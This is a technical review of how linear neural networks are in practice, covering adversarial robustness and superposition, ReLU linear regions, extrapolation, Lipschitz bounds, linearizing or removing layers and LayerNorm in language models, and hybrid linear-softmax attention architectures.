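Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input, though they could not tell whether robustness caused the smaller number or resulted from it. *SORA* (2026) describes ELLE, a penalty from 2024. It takes two random points near an image and a third on the line between them, and compares the loss at the third with a weighted average of the losses at the other two. ELLE helps prevent the failure that can occur when adversarial training uses very short searches.

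### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not agreed on a single cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for the target by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear explanation, but over internal features instead of pixels.

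Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition directly in the image network ResNet18, so they tested only how adversarial training affected it, using an indirect measure of superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and treats it as an addition to the older explanations.

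Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition with fragile patterns. In a small model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the weak ones. However, the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the model was trained to reproduce its inputs, not classify them. Nobody has confirmed this mechanism in a real image classifier.

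Robust training also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures this reduction using models from a public leaderboard, including 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers published between 2018 and 2024.

### Counting linear regions

For inputs far from the training data, the useful fact about a ReLU network is that it consists of linear pieces. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its weighted sum. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is one affine function. Tao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Piecewise Linear Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, give a small example, which takes two ReLU units and a direct path from the input:

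f(x) = x + 2 − 2ReLU(x + 1) + 2ReLU(x − 1)

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below −1 | Off | Off | x + 2 |
| x from −1 to 1 | On | Off | −x |
| x above 1 | On | On | x − 2 |

Two units have four possible on-off patterns, but only three occur here, because any x above 1 is also above −1. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off at a straight line, and ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions. With more inputs, the regions are flat-sided shapes called convex polytopes.

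Sattelberg (2026) reports in *Local Linearity of ReLU Neural Networks* that the maximum number of linear regions typically grows exponentially with depth, but many networks have far fewer. Along any line through the input space of an untrained network, the number of linear pieces grows only in proportion to the number of ReLU units. The number of pieces along a line can still be large. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted about 2,600 to 14,100 on average, depending on the network, between an all-black image and a CIFAR-10 photograph.

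### Outside the training range

The number of regions is finite, so a straight line leading away from the data eventually enters a last region. From there on, the network's output changes at a constant rate along the line. In the example above, the last region begins at x = 1.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that a trained network's predictions usually become linear soon after its inputs leave the range of the training data. For two-layer networks in the lazy regime, they proved that the slope along a line from the origin approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

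A ReLU network that continues in a straight line outside its training range misses any target that keeps curving. If it has learned x² almost perfectly between −1 and 1 and continues along the line 2x − 1 beyond x = 1, it predicts 19 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

A linear model fitted to x² over the same range is the constant 1/3, so it predicts 0.33 at x = 10. We can state its prediction for any input in advance, but this one is even further from the true value of 100 than the ReLU network's.

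A ReLU network can extrapolate a linear target correctly, but only if its training data cover enough directions. If y = x and all training inputs are positive, x and ReLU(x) both fit the data perfectly, but at −5 they give −5 and 0. Xu and colleagues proved that for d inputs, 2d well-chosen examples are enough, with one on each side of the origin along each of d directions. A linear model without a bias needs only d examples, because its output on one side of the origin determines its output on the other.

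Other activation functions extrapolate differently. A two-layer network with the activation z² extrapolated quadratic targets well, but a four-layer one did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. For some tasks, the right non-linearity can be built into the network. Finding the shortest route through a graph, for example, requires repeatedly adding distances and taking the minimum. If the architecture takes the minimum, the learned parts only need to compute the linear step, and the network can handle larger graphs than it was trained on.

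Linear growth can also make a classifier overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. If scores of 2 and 0 grow in proportion to distance, an input ten times as far out gets scores of 20 and 0, and the first class's softmax probability rises from 88% to 99.9999998%. Goodfellow and colleagues gave their digit classifiers 10,000 images of pure noise. The maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98% of the images, softmax regression for 60%, and the RBF network for none.

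### Bounds on sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|  for all inputs x and y

where |x − y| is the distance between the inputs. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also describes it as the size of the steepest slope anywhere. If the sign of an output decides the class, the output is 3 and L is 5, no change shorter than 0.6 can flip the answer.

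For a linear model, the Lipschitz constant L is the length of the weight vector. With 10,000 weights of size 0.05, L is 0.05 × √10,000 = 5. Changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the output can shift by at most 5. It shifts by the full 5 if each pixel changes in the direction of its weight's sign, but random changes of the same size typically shift it by only 0.05. Even an exact Lipschitz constant is therefore a poor guide to the effect of ordinary noise.

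The Lipschitz constant L is also hard to find for deep networks. *Incremental stability in p = 1 and p = ∞* (2026) explains that every network has one if its activation functions do, but that approximating it to arbitrary accuracy is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. A common shortcut is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change, then multiply these factors together. This never underestimates L, but often greatly overestimates it.

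The ReLU network for exclusive-or, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), is a simple case. Its first layer can stretch a change by up to a factor of 2 and its second by up to √5, so the product is about 4.5. The true constant is √2, or about 1.4. To reach 4.5, one hidden unit would have to rise while the other fell, which is impossible because both rise and fall with the same sum. These errors multiply with depth, so if each of ten layers contributes a factor of 2 to the error, the bound is 1,024 times too large.

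Some methods get tighter bounds than the product by considering the layers together. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) does this with an optimization method called semidefinite programming. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) tightens bounds by restricting them to a small region of inputs, where each activation function has a narrower range of possible slopes. For example, near (0.2, 0.2), the first unit of the exclusive-or network is always on and the second is always off, so the network's slope is exactly √2.

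### Knowing an output and trusting it

A model with a small Lipschitz constant can still be inaccurate. For example, a classifier that gives the same answer for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero and a perfectly predictable output.

We can also know exactly what a complicated network will do and still have reason to distrust it. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied their algorithm, which calculates the output at every point on a line, to ACAS Xu, a ReLU network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. On one line, it found a stretch where the network recommends a strong left turn, although it recommends a weak left turn on either side. Testing separate points along that line had missed the stretch. The algorithm also found a region behind the aircraft where the network may respond to an intruder on the left by recommending a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

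## Removing non-linear parts from trained networks

A ReLU network can have thousands of linear pieces, but a trained network may not depend on most of them. To test this, researchers replace non-linear parts with linear ones and measure how much worse the network performs. The result depends on whether the network needs the non-linearity to find good weights during training, to perform well on typical inputs afterwards, or only to handle a few unusual inputs. Even if a test shows that the network does not need it for one of these purposes, the network may still need it for another.

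### Before and after training

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, compared the first two needs. They worked mostly with image networks, whose layers consist of channels that each compute one feature at every position in the image. They replaced each channel's ReLU with a function that has an adjustable slope α for negative inputs:

PReLU(z) = z if z ≥ 0, and αz if z < 0

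At α = 0 this is ReLU, and at α = 1 it is simply z, which is linear. They then continued training with a penalty of

ω Σᵢ |1 − αᵢ|^0.5

where ω sets the strength and the sum runs over all channels. The square root favours making a few channels fully linear over making all of them slightly more so. For two ReLU channels the sum is 2. It falls to 1 if one channel becomes linear, but only to 1.41 if both slopes rise to ½. Once a slope passed 0.99, the channel counted as linear and stayed that way.

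The table shows the accuracy of a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The last column shows the accuracy of a new network trained from random weights with the same channels linear from the start.

| Dataset | Residual connections | Original | Linearized after training | Linear from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 92.7% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
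| CIFAR-10 | No | 84.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 69.9% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 56.7% | 54.8% | 45.3% |

The networks in the last two columns can represent the same functions, and they did about equally well on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 without residual connections, the network that was linear from the start scored 9.5 points lower, so the extra non-linearity had helped training find better weights, even though the finished network could work without it.

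In a second experiment, they switched the penalty on at different times and switched it off once 80% of the channels were linear. Networks linearized later did better, especially on harder datasets, and the timing mattered most in the first 15 passes through the training data. A small transformer that translated German into English showed the same pattern over its first 20 passes.

As the penalties got stronger, accuracy stayed high at first and then collapsed. One 56-layer network still scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10 when an average path through it crossed only 2.7 non-linear units (counting the two branches of each residual connection equally). Networks that started wider and deeper ended up with about the same number of non-linear channels per layer and average path length as smaller ones, while harder datasets left longer paths. These accuracy scores are averages, so they do not show whether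 the lost accuracy was concentrated in unusual images.

### Similarity between successive layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map can predict the output of a transformer block from its input. They collected the token vectors before a block (X) and after it (Y), subtracted the averages, scaled each set to a total size of 1, and computed

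score = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²

where the minimum is over all matrices A. A score of 1 means that some linear map reproduces the output exactly. In GPT, LLaMA, OPT and other language models, the scores were close to 0.99.

However, the residual connection can produce such a score by itself. It makes the output y = x + f(x), where f is everything the block computes. Suppose f(x) is uncorrelated with x and has a tenth of its standard deviation. If x has a variance of 1, f(x) has a variance of 0.01 and y has a variance of 1.01. The identity map, which predicts that y equals x, leaves 0.01 of that 1.01 unexplained, so it explains 99% of the variance.

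The calculation holds however non-linear f is. For example, if x is standard normal and f(x) = 0.1(x² − 1)/√2, the best linear function of x still scores 0.99 at predicting y, even though no linear function of x scores above 0 at predicting f(x).

Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed this problem. They found that each block adds only a small vector to its input, and that the scores fell significantly when they subtracted the input from the output. Small non-linear steps can also accumulate. If each of 32 blocks adds a term that is a tenth the size of the current vector and uncorrelated with everything before it, the first vector explains only 1/1.01³², or about 73%, of the variance in the last.

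In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) had already tested MLP layers without the residual path. They fitted a linear regression from each MLP layer's input to its output in BERT, an older language model, using almost 900,000 tokens. The regression left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. This is compatible with a score of 0.99. If an MLP layer's output is a tenth the size of x and a linear map misses half of the output's variance, the map misses only about 0.5% of the variance of their sum.

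Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small language models with a penalty that pulled the vectors of successive layers closer together. What the layers added became less linear, which shows that layers can have similar vectors without being linear. The larger model's average score on a set of language tasks also rose, from 43.3 to 46.1.

They also deleted the most linear blocks of trained models, or replaced them with linear maps trained to imitate them. Deleting a few blocks did little harm, and replacing them did less. These experiments measured average performance. But in some layers of the language model OPT-1.3B, the linear fit had much larger errors on a few tokens, so those tokens depended on the non-linearity far more than the rest.

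### Linear replacements for MLP layers

A linear map can explain most of the variance and still miss something the model's predictions depend on, so it is better to measure the effect on those predictions. The usual measure is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over a text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both.

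In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP layer at a time with a linear map fitted on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, leaving the residual connection in place. The table shows the increase in perplexity for the three models in which Balogh tested all or nearly all layers. Pythia is a family of open models made for research.

| Model | Layers tested | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
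|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | All 24 except the first | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | All 36 | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | All 32 | 1.9% | 513% |

The 513% increase came from replacing Pythia's first layer. Replacing layers in the middle of each model usually caused only a small increase, but the results do not support a single figure for how much non-linearity transformers need.

The increase in loss also varied greatly between tokens. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, the replacement raised the loss by 0.003 for the median token, which means the probability of the correct token fell by 0.3%. For the worst 5% of tokens, the loss rose by at least 0.45 and the probability fell by 36% or more.

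Balogh also could not list the sensitive tokens in advance. Of the tokens that needed the non-linear layer in one set of Wikipedia articles, 149 also appeared in a second set, and only 47 of those needed it there. Whether a token needed the layer depended on context, and a simple classifier given the layer's input predicted this only slightly better than chance.

Balogh then linearized several layers of GPT-2 Medium, starting in the middle and fine-tuning briefly after each one. With fewer than five linear layers, the model's perplexity improved, but fine-tuning may explain that. With five, perplexity matched the original, and with twelve it was 72% higher. In a longer experiment, a version with four linear layers improved on Wikipedia text by 13.5%, while an ordinary fine-tuned model improved by 14.8%. The best version used gates to blend the linear maps with the original non-linear layers,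 and it improved by 17.3%.

Results on other text were worse. After Balogh replaced the four layers, perplexity was 17.9% higher on Wikipedia text and 36.7% higher on LAMBADA, a test built from fiction. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, perplexity was 10.2% lower than the original model's on that text but 38.6% higher on LAMBADA. Most of the damage on LAMBADA was there before fine-tuning, perhaps because the linear maps had been fitted to Wikipedia text, although Balogh attributes it to the fine-tuning.

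### Newer models and harder tests

*Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) replaced attention layers in newer models with linear maps, without retraining. Each map computes a token's output from that token's own vector, so the layer also stops moving information between positions. Linear attention is a different replacement that keeps this movement. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 attention layers. The average covers eight benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each.

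| Attention layers changed | Average, linearized | Average, deleted | MMLU, linearized | MMLU, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.2% | 70.2% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| 8 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| 12 | 69.1% | 67.9% | 64.8% | 63.3% |
| 16 | 62.5% | 55.2% | 39.1% | 27.2% |

Deleting eight attention layers did as little harm as linearizing them, so these layers contribute little to the benchmark scores. The small loss from linearizing them is therefore not evidence that they are linear. Linearizing starts to outperform deletion at 12 layers and does much better at 16, though by then the MMLU score has collapsed. Linearizing 12 whole blocks, including their MLP layers, lowered the average score to 50.4%. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, Erdogan and colleagues linearized 32 of 80 attention layers with no drop in the average.

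A small drop in the average score can also hide a large drop on one task. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) replaced consecutive blocks, about a quarter of Llama 2 7B, with a single linear map. The average score over ten benchmarks fell only from 45.3% to 41.9%, and the MMLU score barely changed, but the score on a test of Chinese idioms fell from 41.6% to 25.2%.

Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they can miss serious damage. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted a quarter of the layers of a Llama model and retrained it. The model kept about 90% of its original performance on such benchmarks, but only 63% on tasks that required writing a solution or a summary.

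Even after retraining specifically on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models with deleted layers scored lower on it than the originals. The shortened Llama model reached 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the original, and a shortened Qwen model reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Deleting even one middle layer of Llama could impair its answers to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Deletion removes linear and non-linear computation together, so the damage may not be due to lost non-linearity. Still, multiple-choice scores alone are not enough to show that a layer's non-linearity is unnecessary.

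### Removing normalization from GPT-2

Normalization is non-linear because it divides each vector by its own standard deviation. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) replaced this divisor with a constant, the average standard deviation over some sample text. If the constant is 1, the vectors (1, 3) and (2, 6) become (−1, 1) and (−2, 2), so doubling the input now doubles the output.

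Removing normalization from every layer at once broke the model beyond repair, and its loss stayed far above 20, compared with about 3 normally. When Heimersheim removed it from one layer at a time and fine-tuned in between, the smallest GPT-2 recovered, using about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one processor. Its loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned with normalization.

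*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, adding a penalty that kept the standard deviations similar across tokens. The table compares the resulting models with controls that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept normalization. OpenWebText is the kind of text used for fine-tuning, and The Pile is a more varied collection.

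| Model | OpenWebText loss, control | OpenWebText loss, no normalization | Pile loss, control | Pile loss, no normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.851 | 2.885 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.575 | 2.658 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.750 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.467 | 130.2 |

The OpenWebText columns show results on typical inputs, where the removal increases loss only slightly, though longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the increase. The XL model's average loss of 130.2 on The Pile comes from rare inputs. Its median loss there was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, and 99.9% of its losses were below about 49. To raise the average to 130, the remaining 0.1% must average more than 100,000. When Baroni and colleagues removed sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters, the XL model's loss was 2.399, only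 0.025 above the original's.

Normalization limits the size of the final vector, and therefore of the token scores. Replacing it with a constant divisor removes this limit, so an unusual input can make the model assign extremely high probability to a wrong answer.

The models without normalization were also overconfident on ordinary text. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons", MLP units that affect all token scores about equally. In the original model, these neurons can lower confidence by enlarging the final vector, which makes normalization shrink the rest of the vector. Disabling the three strongest raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the version without normalization.

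All these models had learned with normalization in place, so removing it during training is a separate matter. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a method that starts training with ordinary normalization and gradually turns it into a fixed linear map. In tests on GPT-2 and on simple children's stories, removing normalization inside the blocks raised the loss slightly and made the model up to 1.18 times as fast. Removing the final normalization as well was more fragile, because that layer controls the scale of the output.

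### What became easier to analyse

Heimersheim mainly wanted to make language models easier to explain. Researchers often want to know how much one attention head directly adds to the score of a particular token. With normalization, removing the head's output also changes the divisor, which rescales everything else. The standard shortcut, direct logit attribution, ignores this by holding the divisor fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that its average error in the smallest GPT-2 was 49% of the average size of the true effect with normalization, and zero without it.

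Attribution patching, another shortcut, uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a set of activations with those from a different prompt. Its errors, which many researchers had blamed on normalization, were about as large in networks without normalization. This suggests that the errors come from other non-linear parts.

It is also uncertain how far explanations of the altered models apply to the originals. *Why bother with geometry?* (Mickus and Vázquez, 2023) split the vectors of translation models into contributions from different parts. The results could vary more between training runs for the same language pair than between models for different translation tasks. Heimersheim's models start from the original's weights, so they should resemble it more closely than separate training runs resemble each other, but the loss of the confidence neurons shows that at least one mechanism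 does not carry over.

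## Language models that mix linear and softmax attention

Softmax attention needs a lot of computing resources for long texts, so designers of language models often use linear attention instead. In large models they usually keep some softmax layers, and such models are called hybrids.

### From softmax attention to a running memory

Let q_t, k_t and v_t be the query, key and value that an attention head computes for the token at position t. The output of softmax attention is then

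o_t = Σᵢ exp(q_t·kᵢ) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(q_t·kᵢ), with both sums running from i = 1 to t

Models also divide each product q_t·kᵢ by a constant, which makes no difference here. Because the exponential acts on the query and key together, the head cannot sum over earlier keys and values until it has the query. It therefore has to store them all, in what is called the KV cache.

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, derive linear attention by replacing exp(q·k) with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ computes a fixed list of features from each vector. Many versions also drop the denominator. If the features are simply the vectors themselves, the output becomes

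o_t = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q_t) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q_t

Here vᵢkᵢᵀ is the matrix of all products between an entry of vᵢ and an entry of kᵢ. The query is now outside the sum, so the head can keep a running total:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ  and  o_t = S_t q_t

The matrix S_t is the head's memory. It starts at zero, and its size stays fixed however many tokens the head processes. The head can discard each key and value once it has added them to S_t.

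No finite list of features reproduces the exponential exactly, because the series exp(q·k) = 1 + q·k + (q·k)²/2 + (q·k)³/6 + … has infinitely many terms. With keys of 128 numbers, the squared term needs 8,256 features and the cubed term needs 357,760.

### What is linear

For a fixed memory, the output S_t q_t is linear in the query. For a fixed key and value, the update adds a constant matrix to the old memory, so it is affine in that memory. But the layer as a whole is not linear in its input, because doubling every token vector doubles the query, keys and values, which makes the output eight times as large.

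The name also fits the cost of processing a text, which grows in proportion to its length.

### Costs in long texts

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts the operations each kind of attention needs, excluding those that produce queries, keys and values. In a text of L tokens, a softmax layer with vectors of length d needs about 2Ld operations per token on average. A linear layer with H heads needs between 5d²/H and 8d²/H per token, depending on its update rule but not on the length of the text. The table uses d = 2,048, 16 heads and the linear rule that needs the most operations.

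| Text length in tokens | Softmax attention, operations per token | Linear attention, operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 17 million | 2.1 million |
| 32,768 | 134 million | 2.1 million |
| 1,048,576 | 4.3 billion | 2.1 million |

The softmax layer also stores 4,096 numbers for every token, unless it compresses them. The memories of the 16 linear heads hold 262,144 numbers in total, as many as the softmax layer stores for 64 tokens.

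By this count, linear attention takes less computation for any text longer than 512 tokens. In practice, the text must be longer than that before linear attention is faster, partly because existing linear layers often spend more time moving data than calculating. In *Every Attention Matters*, Han, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared their Ring-linear hybrids with softmax versions of the same models. The hybrids processed prompts faster only when the prompts were longer than about 8,000 tokens, and were more than 2.5 times as fast above 128,000.

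### Recalling one value among several

Suppose a head has stored two pairs, and the keys k₁ and k₂ have length 1 and an overlap k₁·k₂ of 0.5. To ask for the first value, the head uses k₁ as the query. Linear memory returns

S k₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) = v₁ + 0.5v₂

The answer contains half of the wrong value. If softmax attention gives the two keys scores of 10 and 5, it puts e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁵), or 99.3%, of its weight on v₁.

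Those scores correspond to a query of 10k₁. A larger query makes softmax more selective, but linear memory would return 10v₁ + 5v₂, with the two values in the same proportion as before.

The interference grows with the number of pairs. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 other pairs, whose keys are random vectors of length 1 in 128 dimensions. The overlaps of these keys with k₁ are typically about 0.09, and if the values are unrelated and equally long, the combined error is about 2.8 times as long as the correct value. With the same keys and a query of 10k₁, softmax still puts about 94% of its weight on the correct value. Linear memory would make no errors if all the keys were perpendicular, but 128 dimensions allow at most 128 perpendicular keys.

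### Gates and the delta rule

Designers reduce this interference in two main ways. One is a gate, a number α_t between 0 and 1 that fades the old memory before the head adds a new pair:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

In the two-key example, suppose α is 0.2 when the head stores the second pair. Looking up the second value then returns v₂ + 0.1v₁ instead of v₂ + 0.5v₁. But looking up the first returns 0.2v₁ + 0.5v₂, so the gate reduces interference with new pairs but weakens old ones. With a fixed gate of 0.9, only 0.5% of a pair's strength remains after 50 tokens. Many newer models therefore compute the gate from the current token, so they can keep the memory when nothing important follows.

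The other method is the delta rule:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t(v_t − S_(t−1)k_t)k_tᵀ

The head first reads what the memory returns for the new key, then stores the difference between the new value and that result, multiplied by β_t, a number between 0 and 1. In the example, the memory returns 0.5v₁ for k₂, so with β_t = 1 the head stores v₂ − 0.5v₁. Reading with k₂ now returns exactly v₂, but reading with k₁ returns 0.75v₁ + 0.5v₂. The rule is especially useful when a text gives an existing key a new value, because with β_t = 1 the memory then returns the new value, while plain linear memory returns the sum of the old and new values.

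Wang and colleagues point out that the delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between v_t and Sk_t. The memory is therefore a small linear model that is trained as the network processes its input.

Gated DeltaNet, a common type of linear attention, combines the delta rule with a gate. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a refinement, Kimi Delta Attention, which has a separate gate for each feature of the key, so it can forget some features faster than others. For a given token, all these updates are affine in the old memory. According to *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), this structure allows efficient training because a computer can process chunks of text in parallel.

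### How many softmax layers a model needs

Wang and colleagues trained 72 models with six types of linear attention and different ratios of linear to softmax layers. The larger ones had 1.3 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion tokens. On six tests of general language ability, their average scores mostly stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every ratio.

Recall depended much more on the ratio. The table shows scores on RULER, a set of tasks that includes finding facts in a long text and following chains of references. A model with only softmax attention scored 0.423. HGRN-2 and GLA are types of linear attention with gates but no delta rule.

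| Linear layers per softmax layer | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | GLA | HGRN-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No softmax layers | 0.320 | 0.356 | 0.144 | 0.203 | 0.256 |
| 24 | 0.417 | 0.341 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.338 |
| 12 | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.288 | 0.368 | 0.340 |
| 6 | 0.371 | 0.425 | 0.330 | 0.434 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.436 | 0.332 | 0.395 | 0.397 |

Two of the four types matched the softmax model at three linear layers per softmax layer, and HGRN-2 came close, but GLA never did. Scores did not rise steadily (DeltaNet's fell between the 24:1 and 12:1 ratios), so small differences may be noise. The table leaves out the other two types, whose recall was negligible. One was RetNet, which has a fixed gate.

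Li and colleagues found the same contrast when they converted trained transformers of about three billion parameters into hybrids. Recall improved as they kept more softmax layers, while common-sense scores came close to the original model's with only one softmax layer. They note that linear attention saves little computation on tasks as short as the common-sense ones.

It also matters which layers keep softmax attention. When Li and colleagues kept a quarter of the softmax layers in a Llama model, its score ranged from 0.42 to 0.75 depending on how they chose the layers. There are about 94 million ways to choose which 9 of 36 layers keep softmax, and the value of keeping it in one layer depends on which others keep it. Lan and colleagues therefore give every layer an adjustable blend of both kinds of attention, train all the blends together, and keep softmax where the model relies on it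 most. In a follow-up, *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) test actual hybrids during the search and let their weights adapt, which raised RULER scores by another 2.4 points on average.

### Ring-linear

Han and colleagues chose how many linear layers to use per softmax layer by training models with different ratios and fitting curves relating training loss to training computation. For the same computation, the hybrids had consistently lower loss than models with only softmax attention, and seven linear layers per softmax layer did well with large amounts of computation. The team used four linear layers per softmax layer in Ring-mini-linear, which has 16 billion parameters, and seven in Ring-flash-linear, which has 104 billion.

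These fits cannot determine how many softmax layers a model needs for recall. Wang and colleagues warn that training loss mainly reflects performance on short texts. In their experiments, general language scores hardly changed with the ratio of linear to softmax layers, but recall did.

Han and colleagues made the released models from softmax models already trained on 20 trillion tokens. They converted most of the attention layers, then trained the smaller model on another 600 billion tokens and the larger one on another trillion. The further training restored over 98% of the original performance in most categories, with small losses in reasoning and specialist knowledge.

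After further training, the larger hybrid scored about the same as its softmax counterpart on most reasoning tests. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 86.5% and the softmax version 87.0%. Single scores can vary a lot, however. On DROP, a reading test, the larger hybrid scored 5.8 points above its softmax counterpart, while the smaller hybrid scored 5.4 points below its counterpart.

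Both Ring-linear models use fixed gates, as do the RetNet hybrids with negligible recall, so the type of gate alone does not explain the poor recall. Gate settings also matter. Han and colleagues reduced training loss by about 0.04 just by changing how the rate of forgetting varied between heads.

### Linear layers build the query

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that linear layers help softmax layers retrieve information by preparing the query. They gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key.

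Qwen3.5-9B repeats a pattern of three linear attention layers followed by one softmax attention layer. When Zeng and colleagues cut the network off after each layer in turn, it performed at chance until they included one particular softmax layer, which they call the reader.

They then ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. At the last token, they replaced the second prompt's output from the three linear layers just before the reader with the first prompt's output. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases, although the second prompt's text had not changed. Replacing the output of any other group of linear layers had no effect. Replacing only the memories of those three layers had the same effect in 99% of cases, so the memories carry the information about which key to look up.

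The reader compares a query with the dictionary's keys, and the linear layers could have affected either. Zeng and colleagues computed each without those layers, one at a time. The reader gave most attention to the correct entry in only about half of the prompts when the query was computed this way, but in all of them when the keys were.

Removing the same three layers reduced the reader's attention to the correct entry from 83% to 6%. Accuracy misleadingly stayed at 100% because later softmax layers retrieved the answer instead. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less of this redundancy, removing the corresponding layers cut accuracy to 13%.

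The first group of linear layers has a simpler role in this task. Removing these layers reduced accuracy to 1%, but replacing them with a linear map applied to each token separately restored it to 100%. The same replacement raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7, so the original layers also have functions that the dictionary test does not measure.

The query-building layers also worked in another family of models. When Zeng and colleagues put these layers from Qwen3.5-9B into Granite 4.0-7B, with linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors, Granite answered 94% of the questions correctly. When they replaced the layers with a linear map applied to each token separately, it answered only 14% correctly. Such a map cannot move information between positions, so the comparison does not show whether the layers' non-linear parts were necessary.

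All this evidence comes from short artificial dictionaries with one-token answers. In the largest models tested, several groups of linear layers prepared queries for different softmax layers.

### Hybrids in released models

The table lists the layer counts of several models with public weights. The figures come from Han and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and two pages by Sebastian Raschka, *Hybrid attention* and *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Mamba-2 comes from a separate line of research on state-space models, but its memory update has the same form as linear attention with a gate.

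| Model | Type of linear layer | Linear layers | Softmax layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H (1B and 7B) | Mamba-2 | 36 | 4 | 9:1 |
| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 | Lightning Attention (fixed gate) | 28 | 4 | 7:1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Mamba-2 | 40 | 8 | 5:1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 | 23 | 6 | 3.8:1 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | Gated DeltaNet | 45 | 15 | 3:1 |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Kimi Delta Attention | 69 | 24 | 2.9:1 |

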